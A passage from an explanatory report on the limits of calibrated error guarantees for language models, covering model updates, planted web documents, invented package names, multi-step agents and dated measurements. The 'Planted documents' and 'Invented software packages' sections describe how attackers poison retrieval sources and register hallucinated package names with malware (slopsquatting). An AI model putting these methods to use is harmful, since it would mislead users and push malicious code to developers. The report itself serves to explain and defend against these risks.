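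The damage varied greatly between models and datasets, and some changes raised coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no way to predict the effect of a particular change. Their simplest repair is to calibrate with every setting the developer might use and apply the most conservative threshold. This restored coverage to the target in nearly all cases but made the answer sets larger. A system that abstains would instead answer fewer questions.

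Calibration data can't include claims from a model that doesn't exist yet, so the guarantee may fail when a new model is introduced. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested filters that remove doubtful claims from long answers. When they calibrated on GPT-4's claims and filtered those of Qwen3 4B, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. Filters using some entailment-based scores still met the target, but they removed many more true claims and were not reliable with other models.

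A developer can reduce the risk by fixing the model version where the provider allows it, and by regularly re-running a set of stored questions. A change in the scores is a warning, and detecting it requires no labels. After an update, the developer can reuse the reference answers, but people have to judge the new model's answers.

### Planted documents

An attacker can create conditions that were absent from the calibration set. If a system searches the web or a shared document collection, someone can plant a page there that makes a false claim. The model may repeat the claim in every sample, and an entailment model will find that the page supports it, so the false answer is both consistent and faithful to its source.

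Chen and colleagues tested something similar by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in answers with plausible false ones. The share of fully correct answers after filtering dropped sharply as the proportion of false claims rose. Recalibrating with false claims in the calibration set brought the share back to the target, but only if the developer included enough of them, and many more answers were left empty. Planted documents could be harder to handle, because the filters in this test could still compare each claim with a genuine reference text.

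### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack known as slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name and uploads malicious code, which anyone who follows the model's advice then installs.

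*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) tested 16 models on prompts drawn from Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages. The models wrote 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Of their 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7% were for packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

They then picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The name recurred every time for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. A consistency check would catch many of the names that never recur, but attackers have little use for those. They can run the same models and register only the names that do recur. An error rate measured on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor measure of the risk under attack.

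Churilov repeated the study with the same prompts on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. All five invented the same 104 names. These make up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all invented mentions. A second model may therefore confirm the first one's mistake. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 43%.

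About 1% of the invented package names were registered within six months, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes a harmless experiment in which the researcher Bar Lanyado registered "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept inventing, and recorded 30,000 downloads in three months.

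Checking whether a package exists works only until an attacker registers the hallucinated name. Raj and Sahu (2026) found in *Names Can Hurt* that half of the suspect packages in their test were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. They caught these with a classifier that uses the package's name and registry data. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), giving the model retrieved documents cut the average hallucination rate for Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, while DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts layers, raised it to 32.3%. A company can avoid most of the risk by allowing only packages its staff have approved, but this requires maintaining the list and delays some legitimate work.

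### Long answers and agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, installing packages and running the result. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of an error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 33%. In practice errors are rarely independent, because an agent that misreads a file early on may base every later step on that mistake.

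This dependence also makes calibration data less informative. Suppose a developer checks 300 steps from 15 tasks, and the correlation between errors in the same task is 0.3. By a standard formula for grouped data, those steps carry only about as much information as 45 independent ones. A binomial bound that treats all 300 as independent would be far too tight.

Treating the whole task as one example, labeled by whether the final result is right, restores the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter does this for long answers. It calibrates on complete answers, so the claims within an answer can depend on each other without breaking the guarantee. For agents, this takes a lot of expert time, because certifying a 5% limit on the error rate requires at least 59 checked tasks, all successful, and each may take an expert hours to check.

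The online method doesn't need the questions to be independent. Lee, Jung and Park tested it in simulated conversations where one model asked up to ten questions about a passage and GPT-5.4 answered. After 15,000 questions, the error rate was about 11%, close to the 10% target, compared with about 19% without abstention. They judged each answer separately, so the test doesn't show what happens when an agent acts on a wrong answer before anyone rates it.

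### A doubtful certificate or an honest measurement?

Suppose a developer checks 300 randomly chosen answers from those shown in March and finds 12 wrong. The binomial bound gives 95% confidence that at most about 6.4% of March's answers were wrong. This bound requires only random sampling and correct labels, and it holds for March whatever happens in April. To apply it to April, the developer must also assume that April's questions, model and settings match March's.

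If that assumption is doubtful, the dated measurement is the better figure to give users. A certificate adds no evidence about April, and people may stop checking answers because they see the word "guarantee". The certificate may also contain mistakes that few readers would notice. For example, Xu and colleagues calculate their guaranteed share of correct answers as if the accuracy observed in calibration were the model's true accuracy, so a lucky calibration set can make the guarantee too optimistic.

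The certified procedure is still a good way to choose a threshold. It corrects for trying several thresholds, and it shows when a target is out of reach. A developer can also make its assumptions hold by drawing the calibration set at random from a fixed collection of questions, keeping the same model and settings, and having experts grade the answers. A public chatbot meets none of these conditions for long, so its developer should publish any limit with the date, the model version, the source of the questions and the latest measured error rate.
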